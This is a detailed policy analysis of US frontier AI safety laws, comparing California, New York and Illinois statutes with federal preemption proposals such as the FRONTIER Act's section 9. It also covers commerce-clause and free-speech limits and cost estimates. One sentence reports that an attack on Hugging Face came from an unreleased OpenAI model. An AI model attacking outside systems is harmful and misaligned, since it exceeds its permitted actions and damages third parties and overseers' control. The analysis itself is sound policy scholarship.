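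Disclosure could help a foreign rival more directly if it revealed a weakness in a company's security. Redactions and limits on what auditors may copy reduce that risk, but every outsider with access is another person a spy could approach.

But a law could also protect the American lead by making it harder to steal a model's weights, which would give a thief the benefit of years of work. Suppose a law shortens a 26-week lead by two weeks but cuts the chance of a theft that would eliminate the lead from 20% to 10%. The expected lead rises from 20.8 weeks to 21.6. The state laws might not reduce the risk that much, since they require a company to describe its security but set no minimum standard. Bommasani and colleagues add that a serious safety failure could damage foreign confidence in American AI, which would hurt exports even if American models remained the most capable.

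## What one state can regulate, and the cost of differing state laws

Many opponents of state AI laws would accept a single national law. They object to a "patchwork", in which up to fifty legislatures set different rules for the same model. How serious that problem is depends on how far one state's law can reach and how much the laws differ.

### How one state's law reaches a model used everywhere

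Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to make one for California and another for New York. If the framework it writes for California commits it to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, people in Texas get the tested model too.

Other duties can more easily differ between states. A developer can report an incident to one state and not to another. Online services can usually tell roughly where a user is, so a developer could withdraw a model from a state with an expensive rule. A company that earns 1% of its revenue in a state would rather leave than spend 2% of its revenue on complying there. But a developer could hardly leave California, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes as home to most of the world's leading AI companies. A lab based in San Francisco would probably remain subject to the state's law even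 if it refused Californian customers. Developers therefore tend to follow the strictest rule among the states they can't realistically leave. EU law can have a similar effect on companies outside the EU.

### The rule against burdening other states' trade

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that trade even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this principle the dormant Commerce Clause.

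The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which pork producers challenged a California law before the Supreme Court. The law banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the ban treated farmers inside and outside the state alike. This gave up their most promising argument, because the dormant Commerce Clause mainly targets protectionism. They argued instead for a near-automatic ban on state laws that control business beyond the state's borders. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that the justices unanimously rejected this argument. Almost every state law has some effect elsewhere, so such a rule would have threatened a great many of them.

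The producers also argued that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the benefit to Californians, and they lost this argument more narrowly. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted for California because she thought the burden and benefit were too different in kind for a court to compare. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that the decision generally narrowed this limit on state laws.

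Frontier AI laws look legally safer than the pork ban in some respects. SB 53's costs fall largely on California's own companies, so protectionism is an unlikely motive, and the paperwork is cheap relative to those companies' revenue. But a developer can't set aside part of a model for California the way a farmer can set aside some pigs. A judge might also find it easier to weigh compliance costs against lives saved than against a moral objection to small pens. That would help a state whose law clearly reduces a danger and hurt one whose law requires expensive work for little gain.

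A state would have a weaker legal case for regulating work that had no connection to it. New York might struggle to justify rules for a model that a Texas lab trained and used only in-house. The Supreme Court acknowledged in the pork case that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends. New York's act avoids most of this problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Some critics still hope to challenge state AI laws under the Constitution. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Adam Thierer cites an essay on the subject by Kevin Frazier and another by two writers at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

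### The limit on compelled statements

The First Amendment restricts laws that force a company to speak as well as laws that silence it. A framework is a form of speech, so a company could challenge the central duty in the state acts. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
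- Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- A lenient test, also for commercial speech, allows the state to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

In *xAI v. Bonta*, the main AI case so far, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to the ruling, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public choose between models. But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one and warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit,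 the federal appeals court that covers California. A brief filed there, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more information about these systems than companies volunteer.

The Ninth Circuit has blocked two other California reporting laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess the risk that children would see harmful content and explain how they would reduce it. Like the second law, SB 53 requires a company to judge how dangerous its own product is. But deciding whether a model could help someone make a weapon does not usually require the company to judge other people's opinions. SB 53 also lets the company choose its thresholds and methods, so the company does not have to adopt the state's view of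 the danger.

Some reporting duties will be easier to defend under the First Amendment than others. A list of the tests a company ran, with the results, is mostly factual and useful to customers. The regular summary of risks from internal use is less connected to any sale, since customers cannot buy an internal model, but the company does not have to publish that summary. A law that required a safeguard would burden a company more than one that required a report, but it might face less trouble under the First Amendment because it would mainly regulate what the company does.

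The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a First Amendment ruling against SB 53's publication requirement would also threaten similar requirements in the FRONTIER Act. The risk of such a ruling is therefore not a reason to prefer federal law.

### Do the state laws conflict or merely add up?

Opponents of state laws often cite figures from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The number of bills exaggerates the problem, since nearly nine in ten had not become law when the count ended on 10 July. The number of enacted laws is also of little use for judging frontier safety regulation, because it excludes the frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois, which were all enacted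 after that date.

Most state AI laws don't address frontier safety. Lawfare reports that at least 27 states passed laws on deepfakes, and that state measures enacted in 2024 included advisory councils and grant programmes, which may not require anything of developers. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, uses a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of the cost of differing state laws. He cites a projection that the law will cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Even if that projection is right, we can't infer from it what a frontier safety law would cost.

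For each duty in the state frontier laws, the table shows whether a company that meets the strictest version would also satisfy the other states' versions.

| Duty | Strictest version | Would it satisfy the other states? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | New York, which wants detail on all ten subjects | Yes, on the present wording |
| Report with each new model | Much the same in California, New York and Illinois | Yes |
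| Incident report | New York, 72 hours | Yes on timing, but each state wants its own report |
| Outside audit | Illinois, every year | Yes, because no other state requires one |
| Whistleblower protection | California, where an employee can sue under the act | Mostly, though some procedures differ |
| Disclosure statement | New York and Illinois | No, each state wants its own filing |

The laws therefore add duties more than they conflict, and none of these duties forces a company to break another state's law. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives a better example of a conflict in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, where he points to online safety rules that require age checks while restricting the personal information a company could use to do them. His complaint is fair, but those rules don't concern catastrophic risk.

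State frontier AI bills have become more similar since July 2025. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that very different bills could create the patchwork that industry feared, while similar ones could lay the groundwork for a shared standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how New York's governor brought the state's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and CSIS suggests that later bills followed SB 53 once it had become the benchmark. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out some remaining differences that companies have to track.

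Even matching state laws create extra work. If all fifty states required 300 hours of separate paperwork a year, a developer would spend 15,000 hours on it. At $395 an hour, the high contract rate used earlier for compliance work, that would cost about $5.9 million. This is 0.015% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue, but 1.2% for one just above the $500 million threshold. Fines could also add up, because a developer that files an incident report late could be fined $1 million in each of the three states that require such reports. Three attorneys general could also interpret the same sentence differently.

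Another objection to following the strictest state rule on every point is that no legislature voted for the resulting combination of New York's deadline, Illinois's audit, and employees' right to sue under California's act.

### The $600 billion estimate

In a CCIA analysis, the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

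About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade and takes 15% as the average productivity gain from using AI. He then assumes, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would raise the use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

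The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster economic growth. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He assumes that the gain builds up over the decade and that the government collects 17.3% of it in tax. He attributes the whole gain to preemption, so his calculation assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if state laws remained in force. In his text, he claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the decade.

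The extra tax revenue would be about $56 billion if preemption caused a tenth of the gain, and under $6 billion if it caused a hundredth. The analysis gives no basis for choosing between these figures, and it does not subtract the value of any harm that state laws might prevent.

Wagener's earlier estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), was up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracts and $204 billion from tax revenue. By November he had lowered the contracts figure to $39 billion and raised the tax revenue figure to $561 billion. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the $600 billion total depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

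His concern is reasonable for some laws. A company that sells hiring software to small firms might stop selling in a state if it had to redesign the product for that state alone, leaving the firms there without it. But the estimate covers every state law that targets AI, so it is almost no help in estimating the savings if Congress displaced three frontier safety statutes, which mostly require documents from a handful of large developers.

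### What states do well and badly

States have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has not. All three speakers on a panel Keith covered in December doubted that Congress would soon pass a comprehensive AI law. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer, argues that the alternative to state laws is, in practice, almost no lasting federal law. That has been true so far, though Congress might feel more pressure to act if the states had passed no laws.

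Another argument for state laws is that they let the country try different rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" and can give federal lawmakers examples to build on. Illinois's experience should show whether there are enough competent auditors and what they charge. But experiments work best when each state's rule produces a separate result. If developers follow New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere, nobody can compare its effects with those of California's 15-day deadline. State frontier laws are therefore more useful for testing whether a duty is workable than for finding out which version makes people safer.

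State emergency offices also usually lack the expertise and secret information available to a federal agency, which can use classified intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon and call on government weapons scientists. This matters little while states mainly collect documents and incident reports, and Illinois leaves the technical work to private auditors. But it would matter a great deal if a state began to decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

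The objection about democracy is harder to answer. Texans can't vote in California, yet its law affects the models they use. This objection applies equally to laws that are too weak, though people usually raise it against excessive regulation. About one American in nine lives in California, so legislators who considered only their own residents would ignore most of the lives a safety law might save, while still hearing from the AI companies that pay taxes there.

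Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. His own bill doesn't entirely fit that division, since it would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but the two positions are compatible if state law is a temporary substitute for a federal one. He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

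### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to displace state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported. With Congress deadlocked, the company began to help shape those laws instead. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that together work as a national standard, and Congress later copies them. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* says he modelled the plan on the industry's success in getting nearly identical data-privacy laws through state legislatures.

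OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, sets out the federal half of the plan. Congress would start with what California, New York and Illinois require, including frameworks, incident reports, yearly compliance audits and whistleblower protection. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would then override state laws on the same frontier risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods existed, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones could work.

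Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asks states to concentrate on frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warns that additions could cause "policy creep" and wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. That division makes sense because states lack classified information. It would also keep states from judging whether companies' safeguards are adequate, which is the question companies have most reason to want to answer themselves. By September OpenAI was hiring more lobbyists and policy staff for this work, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

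Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken California's two bills and New York's. Lehane said he and his colleagues had been particularly successful working through the two states' governors, who worried that a strict law could cost their states some of the money from AI. A spokesperson for California's governor denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Politico also reports that a political fund partly financed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million opposing the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

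Lehane's model is state privacy laws, many of which privacy advocates saw as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under their frontier acts. But Calvin had expected OpenAI to oppose the audits in Illinois's bill, and he was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed it. The endorsement is evidence against the view that OpenAI simply wants the weakest law it can get.

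Another state law matching the existing ones would do little to make models safer, because developers already follow the strictest state rules nationwide. It would mainly add an attorney general who can enforce those rules and a backup if another state repealed its law. A stricter law in one large state would make a bigger difference, as Illinois showed with audits. OpenAI's August proposal to amend SB 53 would make California's law stricter by requiring closer monitoring of models in training. California's law would then differ from the other two states' laws until they copied the change.

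This makes a standard built from matching state laws unstable, because any large state can tighten the rules for everyone but can't loosen them for the other states. That may be why OpenAI still wants Congress to override the state laws that OpenAI helped shape.

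## Whether federal law should replace state law or set a minimum

OpenAI and much of the industry want Congress to override state laws on frontier AI, while many state legislators and consumer groups want any federal law to leave stricter state rules in place. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried to displace state AI laws in several ways, some with much more legal force than others.

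### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognise three kinds of preemption:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces.
- **Conflict preemption:** A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If a federal law forbade developers to publish details of their hacking tests and a state required them to, the state's rule would give way.
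- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. California* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear power plants, though California could still block new plants for economic reasons.

No federal statute yet sets general safety rules for frontier models, so the state frontier laws have little to conflict with. If Congress passed one, developers could argue conflict or field preemption even if the statute did not mention state law. Legislators who want state laws to survive therefore need to include a clause in the bill that preserves them.

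An executive order has much less power than an act of Congress. The president can use one to direct federal officials, but he cannot make law unless the Constitution or a statute lets him. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law with a binding regulation, but only if Congress has authorized it to. Without Congress, a president who opposes a state law can challenge it in court, withhold federal money where a statute allows that, or try to persuade the state to drop it.

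### Attempts to override state laws without a federal standard

A 2025 Republican budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have displaced every state AI law, except laws of general application, with essentially nothing to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

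President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to fight state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the whole programme at $42.5 billion and reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

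Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order cannot do this directly, but it can still make a state law harder to keep. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a lighter law that relies mainly on notices to the public. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. The suits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already expressed reservations about the original act when he signed it.

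The White House also tried to persuade Utah's legislature not to pass HB 286, a bill much like California's SB 53. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, sponsored it in early 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have required those with popular chatbots to have a plan to protect children, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

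The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed without it. But the episode shows that the administration objected even to a law made up mostly of disclosure duties. Republican voters in Fiefia's district did not punish him for the bill, and in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

On 20 March the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement's theory is that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

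That sentence mostly restates the rule on conflict preemption. It is hard to find a federal scheme that the state law conflicts with, and a policy statement cannot create one. The commission uses a policy statement to explain to companies how it interprets existing law, and a court may interpret the law differently. The theory fits SB 53 especially poorly because a developer can publish its framework and still obey the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

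### The June draft

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, was the first of these attempts to offer substantial federal duties in return. Section 121 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have left in place general laws, common-law claims and rules about how people use AI. Both the bar on state enforcement and the federal duties to publish frameworks and hire outside verifiers would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

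Bullock expects courts would have read the clause broadly. Some federal statutes displace state laws that "expressly regulate" a subject, so a court looks mainly at the state law's wording. The clause's phrase, "specifically regulating", is less clear, and he thinks a court would probably ask what the state law does in practice. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned a California law that banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law barred the state from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not avoid that restriction by banning sales instead.

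On this reading, the draft could have displaced laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas act that forbids developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced state rules on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

Reaction to the draft was hostile. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes objections from the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. Hendrix reports that Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), state legislators from both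 parties (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments of that risk, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their protections for children, and their rules for government purchases and for people and businesses that use AI.

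The change won over Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still criticised the preemption. Trahan's office had listed California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, among the laws the June draft would displace. Under the revised bill, AB 2013 would probably survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

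Press reports have confused the June draft with the new bill. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", and Saxena describes the draft's three-year clause alongside the new bill. Section 9 of the bill has no expiry date, and the official summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions none. Preemption would last until Congress changed the law, so in that respect section 9 restricts the states more than the June draft does.

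The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers state laws already in force. The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, but California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligation because it was already in force when Congress acted. The clause also bars enforcement of state laws, which supports the developers' reading, but the sponsors could prevent years of litigation by deleting "new".

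The clause also displaces state law where the bill imposes no duty of its own. It applies to AI developers in general, whereas the bill's duties apply only above 10^26 training operations. Suppose a company distils a large model into a small one that is dangerously good at biology. The company might fall below the federal threshold, yet no state could require it to disclose its test results for catastrophic risk. The clause also bars states from requiring reports of safety incidents generally, while the federal duty covers only critical ones.

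Elsewhere, the clause leaves states more room than its sponsors may have intended. Read literally, section 9 could displace state requirements for disclosures, outside assessments and reports more clearly than a stricter law requiring a safeguard, such as monitoring AI agents during training. A developer could object that section 9 protects state rules on AI use only if they impose no duties on model development, but that condition limits an exception and does not itself bar any state law. The developer could still argue that the stricter law conflicts with the federal scheme.

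If Utah passed HB 286 again, section 9 would preempt its requirements for a safety plan and incident reports, but not for a child protection plan. Whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, because it concerns disclosures by employees rather than by the developer.

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the clause with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws more protective than the bill and override weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

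### One state law under four proposals

The attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so a state might want outsiders to examine such models. Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that requires an outside laboratory to test any frontier model for catastrophic risks before the company's own staff use it extensively, even if the company never releases it.

| Federal proposal | Would the state's testing law survive? | How long would the bar last? |
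|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | No, because the law is aimed at AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No, because testing before use is part of development | Three years, unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9, July 2026 | No, because the law requires an outside assessment of catastrophic risk | Until Congress repeals it |
| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Probably | No bar on a more protective law |

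Under the June draft, a state's power to require a test depends on when the test takes place. The draft defined development as what a developer does before "deployment", and deployment as making a model available for use, without specifying that the users had to be outsiders. If a state required a test after employees had started using the model, it could argue that the model was already deployed and the rule was valid. The company would answer that an internal model is never deployed, so everything done to it is development.

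Section 9 rules out that argument because it covers outside assessments at every stage, and its definition of a developer expressly includes a company that builds models "for internal use". The state could avoid the clause only by testing for something other than catastrophic risk, such as discrimination against employees.

If federal law only set a minimum, how much protection the state law added would depend on the company. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to let a licensed verifier assess their internal models, but not necessarily before staff use them. For those companies, the state law would add an earlier test. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would face no federal verification, so the state law would clearly be more protective.

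### The case for a federal ceiling

Federal law guarantees a single set of rules only if it replaces state law. Matt Schruers of CCIA says the aim is a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. The existing frontier laws mostly add duties and rarely conflict, so uniformity would currently bring only a modest gain. That gain would grow if several states required their own assessments of safeguards, because the same few experts would have to repeat their work for each state, and each new body with access to a lab's secrets would be another target for spies.

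Bullock best explains why the federal government should be involved at all. He argues that AI may have grave consequences for national security within ten years, and that only the federal government has the expertise and resources to respond. Because a competent regulator takes years to build, he thinks Congress should start now. He gives the example of audits, which Illinois requires every year. The Illinois act gives no agency express power to make detailed rules for auditors, so they may end up competing to be the least demanding. A federal office could set standards for auditors and revoke their licences.

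This is a strong argument for a federal law, but it does not show that federal law must replace state laws. The federal government could build up its expertise while Illinois kept its audit requirement. The argument also depends on federal officials using their powers, and Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

Letting states share enforcement could partly protect against a federal administration that is reluctant to enforce the law. In a summary of the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls this "cooperative federalism", in which federal and state attorneys general enforce a single standard. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general seek penalties. But under the draft, a federal lawsuit would have suspended a state's lawsuit over the same violations. The state's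 case would have been certain to resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore have sued first and settled for a small penalty.

Another argument for a ceiling is that supporters of regulation can accept it in exchange for federal duties on developers. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption, and he accepted serious duties for developers to get that support. If federal verification and emergency powers can pass only with preemption, supporters of regulation have to compare what they would gain with what the states would lose. Considering only state laws in force or already enacted, the July bill looks like a good trade. States would mainly lose disclosure duties, incident reports and one compliance audit, while the country would gain a judgement on whether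 safeguards are adequate, daily fines and a power to suspend dangerous models. The value of the future state laws that Congress would be giving up is much harder to estimate.

### The case for a federal floor

Federal rules can be weaker than the state rules they replace. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and would have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act corrected this but has other gaps. For example, a company that had trained a frontier model and had $600 million in annual revenue would count as a large developer in California. If it had spent less than $1 billion on AI development over three years, it would have no federal duty to publish a framework, and section 9 would prevent California from requiring one.

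The greater danger is that Congress will pass a reasonable law and then not update it as the technology changes. In an example with invented numbers, a federal law prevents 25% of the expected harm from AI each year and never improves. State laws prevent 10% in the first year, and legislators strengthen them by five percentage points every year after that.

| Arrangement | Harm prevented over ten years, in years' worth of harm |
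|---|---|
| State laws only | 3.25 |
| Permanent federal ceiling | 2.50 |
| Three-year federal law and ceiling, after which state laws resume at their first-year level | 2.50 |
| Three-year federal law and ceiling, after which states catch up at once | 3.55 |
| Permanent federal floor | 3.55 |

The permanent ceiling does better than state laws alone for the first six years, matches them in the seventh and does worse after that. The two rows for a three-year ceiling show why an expiry date reassures some people and not others. In this example, the states lose nothing if legislators keep preparing better laws during the freeze, but if the freeze stops their work, a ceiling with an expiry date is no better than a permanent one. On the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

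The example favours a floor partly because it assumes that states will keep improving their laws. If they stopped at 20%, the floor would prevent no more harm than the permanent ceiling, and state laws alone would do worse than either. The example also assumes that a floor is no harder to pass than a ceiling, but a floor offers the industry almost nothing in exchange for new duties. It would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, which cost developers little anyway.

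Bullock's position falls between the two. He called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. He wants Congress to preempt narrowly, one issue at a time. He thinks it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to replace state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

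Section 9 comes close to that exchange. It does not address his other concern, which is that a 2026 law might stay in force long after it has stopped suiting the models it covers. State laws have been far easier to pass than federal ones, so permanent preemption would leave the subject to Congress, the legislature least likely to update its law. Congress could instead end the preemption after three or four years and keep the federal duties. The June draft would have ended both, leaving no federal framework requirement if Congress failed to act. If the preemption alone expired, the states would regain their powers unless Congress acted, and companies that want uniform rules would have a reason to support an update.

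### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

Two safety laws are often harder to compare than two minimum wages, where the higher number protects workers more. Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control over a model, while a state requires one within 24 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state law requires faster reports but covers fewer incidents.

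A court might strike down the state's faster 24-hour deadline if it compared the laws as a whole. If it compared them duty by duty, that deadline would survive for injuries and the federal rule would cover everything else. The duty-by-duty comparison protects the public more, but companies would again have to follow the strictest rule for each duty, which they complain about.

Some duties could make people less safe. A state might require developers to publish full results from tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, which would inform terrorists as well as customers. A state might also set a reporting deadline so short that engineers would spend the first hours of an emergency writing to officials.

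Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November, so it was not clear who would make these judgements. It could be a federal agency, as under the Clean Air Act, which lets California set stricter emission standards for cars if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. The state has to determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the agency can refuse only on limited grounds. But these waivers have become politically contested. The first Trump administration withdrew part of one in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several. The Trump administration has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so it would be a poor judge of which ones should remain in force.

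Courts are more independent but slower. Federal medical privacy rules let "more stringent" state laws stand and define what that means, which gives judges a test to apply. The FRONTIER Act could do the same by treating a state duty as more protective if it covers more developers or incidents, sets an earlier deadline or requires a more thorough assessment, unless it requires publishing information that would help an attacker. The Act could also put the burden of proof on the developer and keep the state law in force until a court decides. Otherwise, a developer might ignore the state law for years while the case was pending.

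A federal minimum might still not save every stricter state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued under state law that her car should have had an airbag. The federal safety statute expressly preserved state-law injury claims, but the Supreme Court rejected hers because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, and a state rule requiring airbags would have frustrated that plan. An AI developer could likewise argue that Congress had meant to leave the choice of a particular safeguard to companies and their verifiers. EPIC's Butler would accept ordinary conflict preemption to settle direct disagreements between federal and state law, but *Geier* suggests that courts can find a conflict even where a company could easily obey both.

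### What the next Congress could pass

Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the next House. The Democrats could then pass a bill setting a federal minimum through the House without Republican votes, but they could not make it law on their own.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override the veto. With every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and they sponsored a version with a ceiling.

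The president has asked for one national standard, but a federal bill that removed state protections would now have to pass a Democratic House. Axios reported in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main bill. Some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

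A veto is not certain. The White House was sceptical of strict duties for AI companies before the summer's break-ins, but it has since signed an accord with the companies that mentions turning the agreed steps into law, and its task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. A bill that began with reporting might win support from both sides. Developers could file one report with a federal office, which would pass it to the states. That would remove duplicate paperwork without stopping a state from asking for more.

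Congress could also attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill. Obernolte had hoped to combine his AI bills into one package for a House vote in December. Lau and colleagues describe AI provisions in the negotiations over this year's defence bill, but these concern chip exports, not state laws. Vetoing a must-pass bill is politically harder, but still possible. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from many lawsuits. Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties, which an AI clause might not attract. Leaders also negotiate these bills quickly and largely in private, which is a bad way to settle the meaning of a phrase like "more protective".

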